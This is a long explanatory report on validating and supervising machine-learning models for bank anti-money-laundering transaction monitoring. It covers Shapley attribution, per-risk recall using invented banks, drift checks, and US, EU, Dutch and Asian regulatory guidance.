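| Recipient, cash, outflow | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Recipient, outflow, cash | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.37** | **0.31** | **0.10** |

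The three values add up to 0.78, the difference between the café's score and the average. Listing every order would be impossible for a model with hundreds of features, but the TreeSHAP algorithm calculates exact values quickly for boosted trees. OCBC uses it to select the ten most influential features behind each alert, according to *Detection, Attribution, Narration*.

The bank links cash to structuring, fast outflow to money mules, and new recipients to shell companies. It then divides each contribution by the alert threshold, 0.70. The café counts as 0.53 of a structuring alert, 0.44 of a mule alert and 0.14 of a shell-company alert. These add up to 1.11 instead of 1, which is why the association calls the result approximate. Adding up these fractions over all alerts gives the alerts per risk, and adding them up over only the alerts that led to a SAR gives the SARs per risk. If investigators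 record the risk behind each SAR, the bank can count SARs per risk directly.

### What Shapley values cannot show

Shapley values explain a model's score but don't identify the customer's crime. Suppose a human trafficker gets a score of 0.06, only 0.01 above the model's average. The Shapley values add up to that 0.01 difference, so they contain almost no information about what the trafficker did. They may show developers which features kept the score low, but they can't cover features that nobody built. The Dutch Banking Association therefore recommends that analysts assign missed cases to risks by hand, which they can do only for misses the bank knows about.

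The values can also mislead when the bank does have an alert. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) cites a warning that correlated features can distort the values. For example, a café's cash total and its number of deposits usually rise together, so the credit for an alert may be split between them. If the bank has linked the two features to different risks, one risk will look better covered than it is.

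Shapley values also depend on the algorithm used to calculate them. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) compared calculation methods on 200 observations and found only moderate agreement between them. The choice of algorithm matters less for boosted trees, because TreeSHAP calculates their Shapley values exactly.

*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) makes the more basic objection that Shapley values credit separate features, while laundering often consists of a pattern of payments. In its cryptocurrency data, different typologies often had overlapping Shapley values. But the most influential features there included the amount, year and day of the week, which don't describe a pattern of payments. If a bank gives its model a feature for fan-outs, where one account pays many others, it can at least see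 when that feature raised the score.

### Must a new model catch every case the rules caught?

When a bank replaces its rules with a model, the cautious approach is to run both systems side by side and require the model to find every case that led to a SAR. The industry calls this standard "no SAR left behind". The Dutch Banking Association considers this standard unrealistic and says a net improvement should be enough, such as more SARs in total, fewer false alarms, or fewer misses for a similar amount of work. It does not consider a parallel run necessary by default.

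The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, published in July 2024, argues that requiring a model to reproduce every old SAR leads to systems that raise too many alerts. Many old SARs were defensive, so a model trained to reproduce them would raise alerts that waste analysts' time. *Part II*, published in August 2025, calls the parallel run "an artefact of a less advanced testing environment", since banks can now test a model on historical data.

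A bank can learn more about how well a model detects money laundering from two years of old payments than from a one-month parallel run on new ones, which is a good argument against using parallel runs to test detection. But historical tests may not reveal that a data feed fails at weekends, so a short parallel run is still useful as a technical check.

The argument about old SARs is weaker. Some were surely worthless, but they are among the few suspicious cases a bank has recorded. If the bank decides which ones were worthless only after the model has missed them, almost any model can pass. The Wolfsberg Group recommends examining the quality of missed SARs, particularly if the bank already rates its SARs. Ratings made before the test are much more convincing than ratings made afterward.

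The Dutch Banking Association's *Technical Model Documentation* (2024) gives an illustrative example in which a new model finds 93 of the 96 cases that a bank's rules had flagged and the bank had reported, plus 16 new ones. A compliance expert concludes that two of the three missed reports were "bycatch", based purely on information other than transactions. The third is a complex case with clear signs of laundering, and the team cannot find a targeted way to detect it with the new model. The bank accepts that the model misses this case, runs both systems for a month to check that the model works reliably, and then switches to the model.

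The decision seems reasonable because the total rises from 96 to 109, but the example does not give the number of alerts. If the model raised twice as many alerts as the rules, lowering the rules' limits might also have found 16 more cases. The complex case may also be a type of laundering that the bank will now miss every time.

### More SARs, but no trafficking cases

The invented bank is an example of how a net improvement can hide a serious loss. Its old rules raised 9,000 alerts last year, which led to 400 suspicious activity reports (SARs). The new model would have raised 1,500 alerts, and analysts judge that 510 of them deserve a SAR.

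| Risk | SARs from old rules | Of these, found by the model | New cases | Total from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring | 200 | 192 | 38 | 230 |
| Money mules | 120 | 115 | 95 | 210 |
| Shell companies | 65 | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Human trafficking | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **400** | **370** | **140** | **510** |

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) rise by 28%, false alarms fall from 8,600 to 990, and the model finds 92.5% of the old cases. These results easily meet the association's examples of a net improvement, but the model misses every trafficking case.

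The association's full method would reveal the problem. The association also asks banks to show improvement across individual risks and to check that no risk is over-represented among the missed cases. Here, trafficking accounts for 4% of the old SARs but half of the 30 missed ones. A bank should therefore treat the check for each risk as a separate condition that a higher total cannot offset.

Otherwise, the bank has to decide how many extra mule or structuring cases make up for a lost trafficking case, which no performance test can settle. The model finds 125 more cases of the other three kinds and loses 15 trafficking cases. If all the SARs are equally reliable, the exchange is worthwhile only if missing a trafficking case does less than about eight times the harm of missing one of the others.

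The bank could avoid this exchange by keeping its trafficking rule until it has a better model, since the association notes that banks can switch off rules one risk at a time. If that rule raises 300 alerts a year, the combined system would still produce only 1,800, a fifth of the old number. But this works only if the new model does not triage those 300 alerts, because it would probably close the same 15 cases.

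Fifteen cases are enough to show that something is wrong. Three would show much less, because even if the model found all three, its recall for that risk could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. For the rarest risks, a bank has to rely more on the model's features, planted test cases and expert opinion.

The Wolfsberg Group wants banks to concentrate on risks they have observed rather than try to cover every typology, and criticises monitoring for typologies that produce little or nothing worth escalating. Dropping such monitoring would free analysts for more productive work. But a bank may have observed no trafficking because its system cannot detect it, so a lack of cases is a good reason to drop a typology only if the bank has tested its ability to find such cases.

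### Independent validation

The people who build a model have an interest in its approval, so others in the bank need to check it. The Dutch Banking Association recommends documentation that gives these validators the definition of the label, the data sources, the model's assumptions, and the results of the chosen and rejected models. It also covers how much the output changes when the features change.

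The association's white paper adds requirements for the test itself. Each customer's records must stay in one part of the data. Developers should keep the test data unseen until the end, compare results across periods, and recalculate performance on many random subsamples to see how much a result depends on a few cases.

The Wolfsberg Group divides the checking of a model among three teams. Model risk specialists examine the data, assumptions and statistics, a compliance team checks whether the controls follow the bank's policies, and internal auditors look at the whole system, including gaps in the laundering methods it covers. The Group complains that these reviews overlap and sometimes contradict each other, so introducing a model takes months instead of weeks. During that time, the bank may miss laundering that the new model would have caught.

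The Group also argues that an imperfect model can be worth using if it finds crime that the bank would otherwise miss. This is convincing when the bank adds a model to its existing rules, because a mistake then mainly leads to wasted reviews. But if the model replaces the rules, a mistake can leave a risk with no control. The Group partly accepts this, saying that a model deserves more scrutiny when the bank relies on it alone to cover a risk.

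### Setting the threshold and closing alerts

The Dutch Banking Association recommends choosing a threshold by weighing the harm of each kind of error, the regulatory requirements and the number of alerts analysts can handle. With enough good labels, a bank may set a target such as 95% recall. The test data show how many known cases each threshold would miss, but the bank has to judge how many are acceptable and should document its reasons.

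OCBC chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which doesn't account for the harm caused by a missed case. The Wolfsberg Group's *Principles for Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Crime Compliance* (2022) instead asks banks to weigh a system's margin for error against the severity of the crime. Using a separate model for each risk makes this easier, because the bank can set a lower threshold for trafficking than for structuring.

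The association also mentions thresholds that change with the available staff. These keep the queue manageable, but the bank misses more laundering whenever analysts are on holiday. A bank that uses them should at least record how many extra cases it would have reviewed at the normal threshold.

Some banks also use scores to decide how thoroughly to review an alert. In an example from the Dutch Banking Association's *Models in alert and event generation* (July 2023), low-risk alerts close automatically, medium-risk alerts get a limited review and high-risk alerts get a full one.

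A small random sample of these automatic closures proves little, as with below-the-line samples. If a bank closes 12,000 alerts a year and rechecks 300 without finding a mistake, it can be 95% confident only that no more than about 120 closures were wrong. Reducing that limit to 12 would take about 3,000 checks with no mistakes.

### Drift and retraining

After launch, precision can stay the same while launderers move to a method the model does not flag. The Dutch Banking Association therefore recommends estimating recall by sampling cases below the alert threshold, and checking whether the data have changed.

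A common check is the Population Stability Index (PSI). The bank divides customers into bands, for example by score, and compares the share in each band at launch, e, with the share now, a:

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose 80% of customers had low scores at launch, 15% had medium scores and 5% had high scores, and the shares are now 70%, 20% and 10%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.013 + 0.014 + 0.035, or about 0.06. By a popular rule of thumb, any PSI below 0.1 counts as stable, so this model would pass even though the share of customers with high scores has doubled. The association lets each bank set its own limit and treats a breach as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a problem.

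A stable PSI is not evidence that the model still detects laundering, because the index mainly reflects honest customers, who far outnumber launderers. If launderers make up 0.1% of customers and all of them move from the high band to the low one, the index hardly changes.

The association says a bank can respond to change by retraining the model, either on a schedule, such as once a year, or when its performance falls below a set limit. If retraining does not help, the bank may need to redesign the model with new features or data. The association advises against fully automatic retraining because labels arrive late and the new version may no longer cover every risk. The invented bank would have to repeat its comparison by risk after each retraining, since the new version could find more mules but miss some shell companies that the old version caught.

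### Models from a vendor

Many banks buy their monitoring software. The Wolfsberg Group says that a bank remains responsible for its use of AI whether it builds the system or buys it. The Dutch white paper has no separate procedure for vendor models, but its tests can apply to them too.

A vendor's average recall at other banks is weak evidence of how the model will perform at a new bank, because those banks have different customers and labels. The bank should test the model on its own past cases and on planted schemes, and split the results by risk. It also needs to know whether the vendor used any of the past cases for training. If the vendor will not disclose the model's features, the bank cannot fully check how they relate to its risks, but it can still test what the model detects. It should repeat the tests after each update, since a new version may miss cases that the old one caught.

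A similar problem arises when a bank uses one model in several countries. The Wolfsberg Group suggests validating the core model fully and then testing only what differs in each country, such as the data feeds. This saves time, but laundering methods can also differ. A model that detects laundering through cash-intensive businesses in one country may do poorly on trade-based laundering in another, even if the data arrive correctly.

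### Who decides what is good enough?

Under the Dutch industry's approach, the bank makes most of these decisions. The Dutch Banking Association's 2023 guidance lets each bank set the minimum performance of its models based on its own risk assessment and risk appetite. The guidance also describes its conditions for using models as considerations, not minimum requirements. The invented bank could therefore declare that it tolerates missing some trafficking cases, and its model would meet the bank's own minimum.

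The 2026 white paper recommends that everyone involved agree on the method and criteria before the bank replaces its rules. This makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result, but the people who agree may all work for the bank.

The association prepared its 2024 documentation guidance in consultation with the Dutch central bank (DNB) and the authorities for financial markets and data protection. DNB still makes its own assessment, and consultation does not mean approval. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *National supervision of banks*, DNB is examining how well banks' risk analyses match their transaction monitoring systems.

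## How do supervisors judge whether a system can be trusted?

Supervisors also have no list of the launderers a bank has missed, so they mainly examine how the bank runs its monitoring. Recent US and EU documents put more weight on whether monitoring works, but they set no minimum recall.

### What a supervisor can check

Data completeness is the simplest thing to check because supervisors do not need to know who the launderers are. If a bank carried out 10.4 million payments in March and its monitoring system received 9.9 million, the bank has to explain what happened to the other 500,000. The same comparison at TD Bank would have shown that most transactions never reached the system.

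Checking whether a system covers a bank's risks takes more judgement. The supervisor compares the bank's risk assessment with the system's rules and features, and looks for risks that none of them could detect. The bank should also be able to show how it chose its thresholds, for example with reviews of cases just above and below each one. The supervisor can also ask whether a customer could ever exceed a threshold, a test that TD Bank's scenarios for Zelle would have failed.

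The supervisor can read the validators' reports, check that the validators did not build the model, and ask the bank to explain individual scores. It can reopen a sample of closed alerts and judge whether the analysts had good reasons to close them. It can also find delays in the bank's records. If alerts appear two days after a payment but wait six weeks for an analyst, a better scoring model will not fix the delay.

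A bank can pass all these checks and still miss most of its launderers. Even if every payment reaches the model and the bank has carefully documented its threshold, the model may give launderers low scores.

### Why not require a minimum recall?

A bank can measure recall only on the launderers it knows about, so requiring a recall of, say, 90% would favour banks that never look for the ones they missed. The table compares two invented banks.

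| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers among customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the system | 600 | 300 |
| Missed, but discovered later | 150 | 10 |
| Measured recall | 80% | 97% |
| True recall | 60% | 30% |

Bank A catches twice as many launderers as Bank B but fails the requirement because it samples unflagged accounts and follows up tips from its branches. Bank B passes, and could raise its score further by sampling less.

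A supervisor could avoid this problem by planting the same artificial schemes at every bank. The results would be comparable, but banks would soon tune their systems to the test, and it would contain only schemes that somebody had thought of. Requiring every bank to review a random sample of unflagged accounts would be fairer but expensive. A bank with a million accounts would need thousands of careful reviews, because finding no laundering in a smaller sample would be weak evidence that its system misses little.

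### The US guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve published the new text as SR 26-2. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also rescinded a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance. The next table draws on a comparison in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

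| Subject | 2011 guidance and 2021 statement | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed suggestions, such as linking pay to the quality of validation | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the developer, independent validation and contingency plans | Understanding the model, monitoring it and analysing its outcomes |
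| Simple rules | Tools that test a single factor are not models | Deterministic rules are not models if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not addressed in 2011 | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
| Legal force | Non-binding, but linked to "supervisory expectations" | Expressly no enforceable standards |

Because of the exclusions, the guidance may cover only some of the steps in handling an alert. Suppose a fixed rule flags a cash deposit, a gradient-boosting model ranks the alert, and a language-model agent recommends closing it. The guidance covers only the ranking. The rule may have an unreachable limit, and the agent's recommendation may simply follow the score it was given, but the guidance covers neither problem. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a rule whose limit a bank set using statistics, because the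 exclusion applies only if no such theory underlies the rule's "design or use".

Sullivan & Cromwell point out that a bank's general duties to manage risk still apply to tools outside the guidance, and that supervisors can act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, for example by skipping a yearly validation, but they can act if its model then fails to detect activity the bank had a legal duty to report.

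The guidance treats models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others, which suggests that transaction monitoring models need fairly thorough checks, though each bank decides how thorough. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it can also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

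More freedom could reduce the number of missed cases if it lets banks introduce better models in weeks instead of months, as the Wolfsberg Group wants. It could also lead to more missed cases, because a model that has drifted may now run for years without an independent review. The OCC said the agencies would ask for views on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, so the gap for language-model agents may be temporary.

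### FinCEN's proposal: judge the programme by its effectiveness

Ten days earlier, FinCEN proposed a broader rule that would cover a bank's whole anti-money-laundering programme, including transaction monitoring. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the proposal distinguishes establishing a programme from maintaining it.

To establish a programme, a bank needs risk-based policies and controls, a compliance officer based in the United States, staff training and independent testing. The controls must be "reasonably designed", and the bank must assess its risks and put more resources into the higher ones. To maintain the programme, it must carry this out "in all material respects". If a bank has established its programme properly, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies would take enforcement or significant supervisory action over how the bank maintains it only after a "significant or systemic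 failure".

TD Bank would still have faced enforcement under this standard. FinCEN's examples of serious failures include a monitoring system that does not capture material volumes or types of transactions, and a bank that keeps ignoring signs that its programme lacks resources. Smaller faults are harder to classify. If a bank monitored everything properly except one payment service, where the limits were too high to trigger an alert, the outcome would depend on whether that service counted as material. Nobody could decide that by counting the laundering that went through the service, because the faulty limits would have kept the laundering from being recorded.

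The proposal would also give banks a reason to adopt new technology. When FinCEN considers action against a bank, it would have to take into account whether the bank does its own analysis or uses innovative methods that produce "demonstrable outputs". Examples include the effective use of AI and federated learning. Responsible experiments with such tools would not by themselves increase a bank's risk of enforcement.

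But banks can demonstrate outputs more easily for some crimes than for others. The hypothetical bank whose new model found more money mules but no trafficking cases could show FinCEN the extra mules, while the trafficking cases it missed would produce no output to show. Giving banks credit for outputs could therefore lead them to put more effort into crimes that victims report quickly, unless FinCEN also asks for results for each risk.

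A second difficulty is that a bank's duties depend heavily on what it knows. In FinCEN's example, a bank's testing reveals that a new type of customer is high-risk. If the bank leaves its controls unchanged, they are no longer reasonably designed. A bank must also update its risk assessment when it "knows or has reason to know" that its risks have changed significantly. A bank that never samples below its thresholds will learn less and so have fewer of these duties. The words "has reason to know" limit this advantage, but FinCEN does not intend to second-guess a bank's reasonable conclusions about its own risks.

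The plan would also give FinCEN more influence over other supervisors. A federal banking agency acting under authority delegated by FinCEN would have to notify FinCEN at least 30 days before taking significant action against a bank, and consider its views. Paul Weiss notes that it is unclear how this would work in practice, particularly under a future administration that wants tougher enforcement.

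Comments on FinCEN's proposal were due by 9 June 2026. The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking agencies in April but proposed a matching rule on 7 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). The rules were still proposals at the end of October. FinCEN intends its rule to take effect 12 months after it issues the final version. An earlier proposal, from 2024, drew industry criticism and never became final.

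Penalties have continued in the meantime. FinCEN fined the broker-dealer UBS Financial Services $125 million in August, and *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* (Meizlish, 2026) reported a far larger penalty in October.

US agencies have also made it easier for banks to resolve alerts by talking to the customer. In September 2026 they clarified that the secrecy rules protect the suspicious activity report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts. Morrison Foerster explains that a bank may ask a customer where money came from or what a payment was for, and may say that a restriction relates to suspected fraud. An analyst who can ask the café owner about the three cash deposits is less likely to report legitimate deposits or dismiss suspicious ones.

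### New York's annual certification

New York State has had more specific requirements since 2017. Part 504 of the rules of its Department of Financial Services requires the banks it regulates to match their monitoring to their risk assessment, document their detection scenarios and thresholds, and check that data pass completely and accurately from their source into the monitoring system. Banks must also test the whole system before and after they introduce it, including the data, the logic of the scenarios, the model and its output.

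Each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the programme complies. This gives a named person a strong reason to ask whether any payments bypass the system. The certification does not require an estimate of how many launderers the system misses, so an honest officer could certify a complete, well-documented system with low recall.

Certification also relies on banks being open with their supervisors, and TD Bank's assurance about Zelle was misleading. In July 2026, New York's regulator fined Swedbank $50 million for withholding information about its links to the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak. Morrison Foerster stress that the penalty was for a lack of candour, not for the underlying anti-money-laundering conduct.

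### What AMLA's draft guidelines ask for

In the EU, AMLA's guidelines on ongoing monitoring will shape how national supervisors read the new regulation. In *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships*, PayTechLaw expects them to become a key reference point. AMLA published a draft in June 2026, and Abbott Pugh reported that the final version followed on 2 December. The details below come from the draft, so the final wording may differ.

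The draft would require banks to consider whether machine learning or other advanced tools would help them detect laundering, but it leaves the choice of technology to them. CMS emphasise that having such a tool does not prove that a bank's monitoring works. The test is whether the bank recognises relevant risks and escalates them in time. According to the consultancy EY's summary, *Die Anforderungen an die kontinuierliche Überwachung der Geschäftsbeziehung*, supervisors should not judge effectiveness by the number of alerts or reports alone. That is sensible, because a bank can increase both by flagging and reporting more customers who have done nothing wrong.

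Banks would have to define, document and regularly recalibrate their system's rules, thresholds and models. They could not accept a vendor's default settings without checking whether these suit their own risks. They could compare customers with a peer group to add to their understanding of the individual customer, but not to replace it. This matters because an anomaly detector may not flag a shell company that behaves like many other shell companies.

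Under the draft, a bank that materially changes its monitoring logic would need a documented plan for the transition and for validating the new system. The draft does not require the new system to catch every case the old one caught, at least as CMS and EY summarise it. A bank could therefore follow the Dutch Banking Association's approach and aim for a net improvement, provided it could show that it still detected its relevant risks.

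The draft allows alerts to be closed automatically only if the analysis finds no material sign of risk and, as EY describe it, people can follow the decision logic and human oversight is effective. A decision tree with ten branches could easily meet the requirement on decision logic. A language model's fluent explanation might not be enough, because it may not reflect what produced the decision. Effective oversight would presumably include rechecking a sample of closures, but the two summaries give no sample size or tolerable error rate. Without these figures, a bank could meet the oversight requirement with a sample too small to give much evidence that the closures were correct.

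### What the industry wants AMLA to clarify

In its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), the Electronic Money Association, whose members include PayPal, Revolut and Stripe, asks whether AI is becoming mandatory. It supports AI where it demonstrably improves monitoring, but wants firms to be free to reject an advanced tool after considering it. Accountancy Europe, which speaks for accountants, also opposes any expectation that firms use costly automated systems that do not suit their business. This is a reasonable request for a small accountancy practice, which would have almost no data to train a system that needs thousands of labelled cases.

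Under the draft, firms that buy a tool from a vendor must have "sufficient information" to oversee, challenge and explain it, but need not understand its full technical workings. The Electronic Money Association wants AMLA to confirm that this does not require firms to have access to source code, model parameters or training data. It argues that a firm can challenge a tool if it understands the tool's role, outputs, main assumptions and limitations.

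The firm can test a tool without seeing the code, but it needs at least to know which of its own past cases the vendor used for training. According to EY, AMLA's draft states that if a tool remains too opaque, firms should not use it for monitoring functions that are material to decisions.

The association also objects to vague terms. The draft requires firms to address data faults that "materially affect monitoring outcomes" but doesn't define what is material. The association also asks AMLA to specify the scope, method, frequency and minimum results of data tests. These requests are somewhat at odds with the industry's preference for flexibility, but materiality is hard to judge. If 2% of payments lack the recipient's name, the bank cannot tell how many launderers it misses as a result. A supervisor could reasonably treat the gap as material if those payments are concentrated in one country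 or product.

The remaining disagreement is about when to check payments. The draft favours checks before or during a payment wherever a firm can do them. The Electronic Money Association replies that most payment firms monitor afterwards, because stopping payments to investigate alerts would delay many legitimate ones, and some patterns appear only after several payments. In the earlier example of money moving in a circle, a check on A's first payment would find nothing. But if €9,000 arrives in a mule account and someone tries to send it abroad within minutes, an alert the next morning is too late to stop it. A bank could therefore hold the few payments with very high scores and review the others later.

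### Automated decisions and the AI Act

Article 76 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows banks to make decisions with automated systems, including AI, under three conditions. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks. A person must intervene meaningfully in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to change the extent of customer checks. The customer must be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

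These conditions mostly protect customers from false alarms. Closing an alert is not on the list of decisions that need human intervention, and no customer will complain about being wrongly cleared. The safeguards in AMLA's guidelines are therefore especially important for missed cases.

It is less clear whether transaction monitoring counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which would bring further duties on data, documentation and human oversight. Annex III of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses, and a bank's monitoring for laundering is not among them. The entry for financial services covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness and exempts those that detect financial fraud. The exemption does not mention laundering, but a system needs an exemption only if an entry covers it.

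The entry for law enforcement is the most likely to cause disagreement. It covers certain systems used by or on behalf of police and similar authorities, including some that profile people while detecting crimes. The better reading is that a bank searching for criminals is fulfilling its own legal duty and exercises no public powers, although one could argue that it acts on behalf of the police. The Act's introductory recitals support this reading. They state that systems FIUs use for administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, and a bank is further removed from law enforcement than an FIU.

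A bank's ordinary monitoring model is therefore probably not high-risk under the 2024 text. This could change if the bank uses the same scores for another purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan.

### The bunq ruling: who has to prove that a method works?

A Dutch court case arose after the central bank, DNB, acting as supervisor, ordered the online bank bunq to change how it checked customers. Bunq relied largely on data and on monitoring what customers did later, rather than asking every new customer in detail about the purpose of the account.

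In October 2022, the Netherlands' highest court for such disputes, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, ruled for bunq on this point. The law required a result but let the bank choose the method, and DNB had not shown that bunq's method failed to achieve that result. DNB won on some other points, so the ruling did not approve bunq's controls in general.

The ruling makes it harder for a supervisor to reject a new method just because it differs from normal practice. To show that the method doesn't work, the supervisor needs evidence, such as customers whose risks the bank clearly misjudged. Missed laundering is hard to find, so a weak method may stay in use for a long time. The bank must still be able to show that it complies, so the records of its tests are very important in a dispute.

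### The United Kingdom, Singapore and Hong Kong

In the UK, much of the detail comes from the industry itself, through the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, which writes guidance for financial firms and submits it to the Treasury for approval. A&O Shearman's *UK JMLSG Final Amendments To Part 1 of AML/CFT Guidance* reports that the group revised its advice on monitoring how effective a firm's controls are, after a consultation in November 2025. The UK regulator's fine on HSBC for untested settings and unchecked data is a good indication of what it enforces.

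Singapore and Hong Kong address AI more directly. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for managing AI risks at all kinds of financial institutions. The guidelines would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI and require controls throughout a system's life. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority went further in encouraging adoption by asking banks in September 2024 to study the feasibility of using AI to monitor suspicious activity and to submit their plans. A Hong Kong bank that keeps using fixed rules therefore has to think about its reasons, much as it would under AMLA's draft.

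### Can supervisors judge results if they cannot see the misses?

The Electronic Money Association wants supervisors to assess how effective monitoring is, not which technology a firm uses. FinCEN's proposal and AMLA's draft both move in this direction. The Dutch civil liberties group Privacy First (2026) considers this unrealistic. It argues that governments know little about whether anti-money-laundering rules work, so firms can hardly be expected to prove that their systems do.

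Article 76 expressly allows automated decisions under conditions, so Privacy First goes too far in concluding that automated systems for detecting crime are currently prohibited. Its reasons are that nobody has demonstrated their effectiveness and that the safeguards are too weak. This is not a convincing case for manual monitoring either, because people who search for laundering by hand also miss an unknown share of cases and cannot read millions of payments a day.

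A supervisor can test two systems on the same past cases and establish that one finds more of them with fewer alerts. It can also prove that a system is bad. A single unmonitored payment type may be enough, or a network that the police uncovered and the system missed. Proving that a system catches most launderers is much harder, because a system can do well on known cases and go a year without a scandal while still missing most launderers.

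This imbalance affects what a supervisor should accept as evidence of effectiveness. If a bank's new model doubles the number of useful reports, the bank deserves credit, but that is no reason to stop sampling accounts the model doesn't flag. A supervisor that rewards the extra reports could also reward the sampling, and treat missed cases the bank finds this way more leniently than those the police find first. Otherwise, Bank A in the earlier example would be better off if it stopped sampling.

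Secrecy makes outside checks difficult. Privacy First says that confidentiality prevents any real debate about how well the systems perform, and that people tend to believe a computer's result when it fits their preconceptions. It proposes giving customers a full right to challenge decisions and creating an independent body that can see confidential information and intervene. Customers' complaints would mainly expose false alarms. To find missed cases, the body would also need the power to have unflagged accounts reviewed, which would mean examining the payments of many more people who have given no cause for suspicion.
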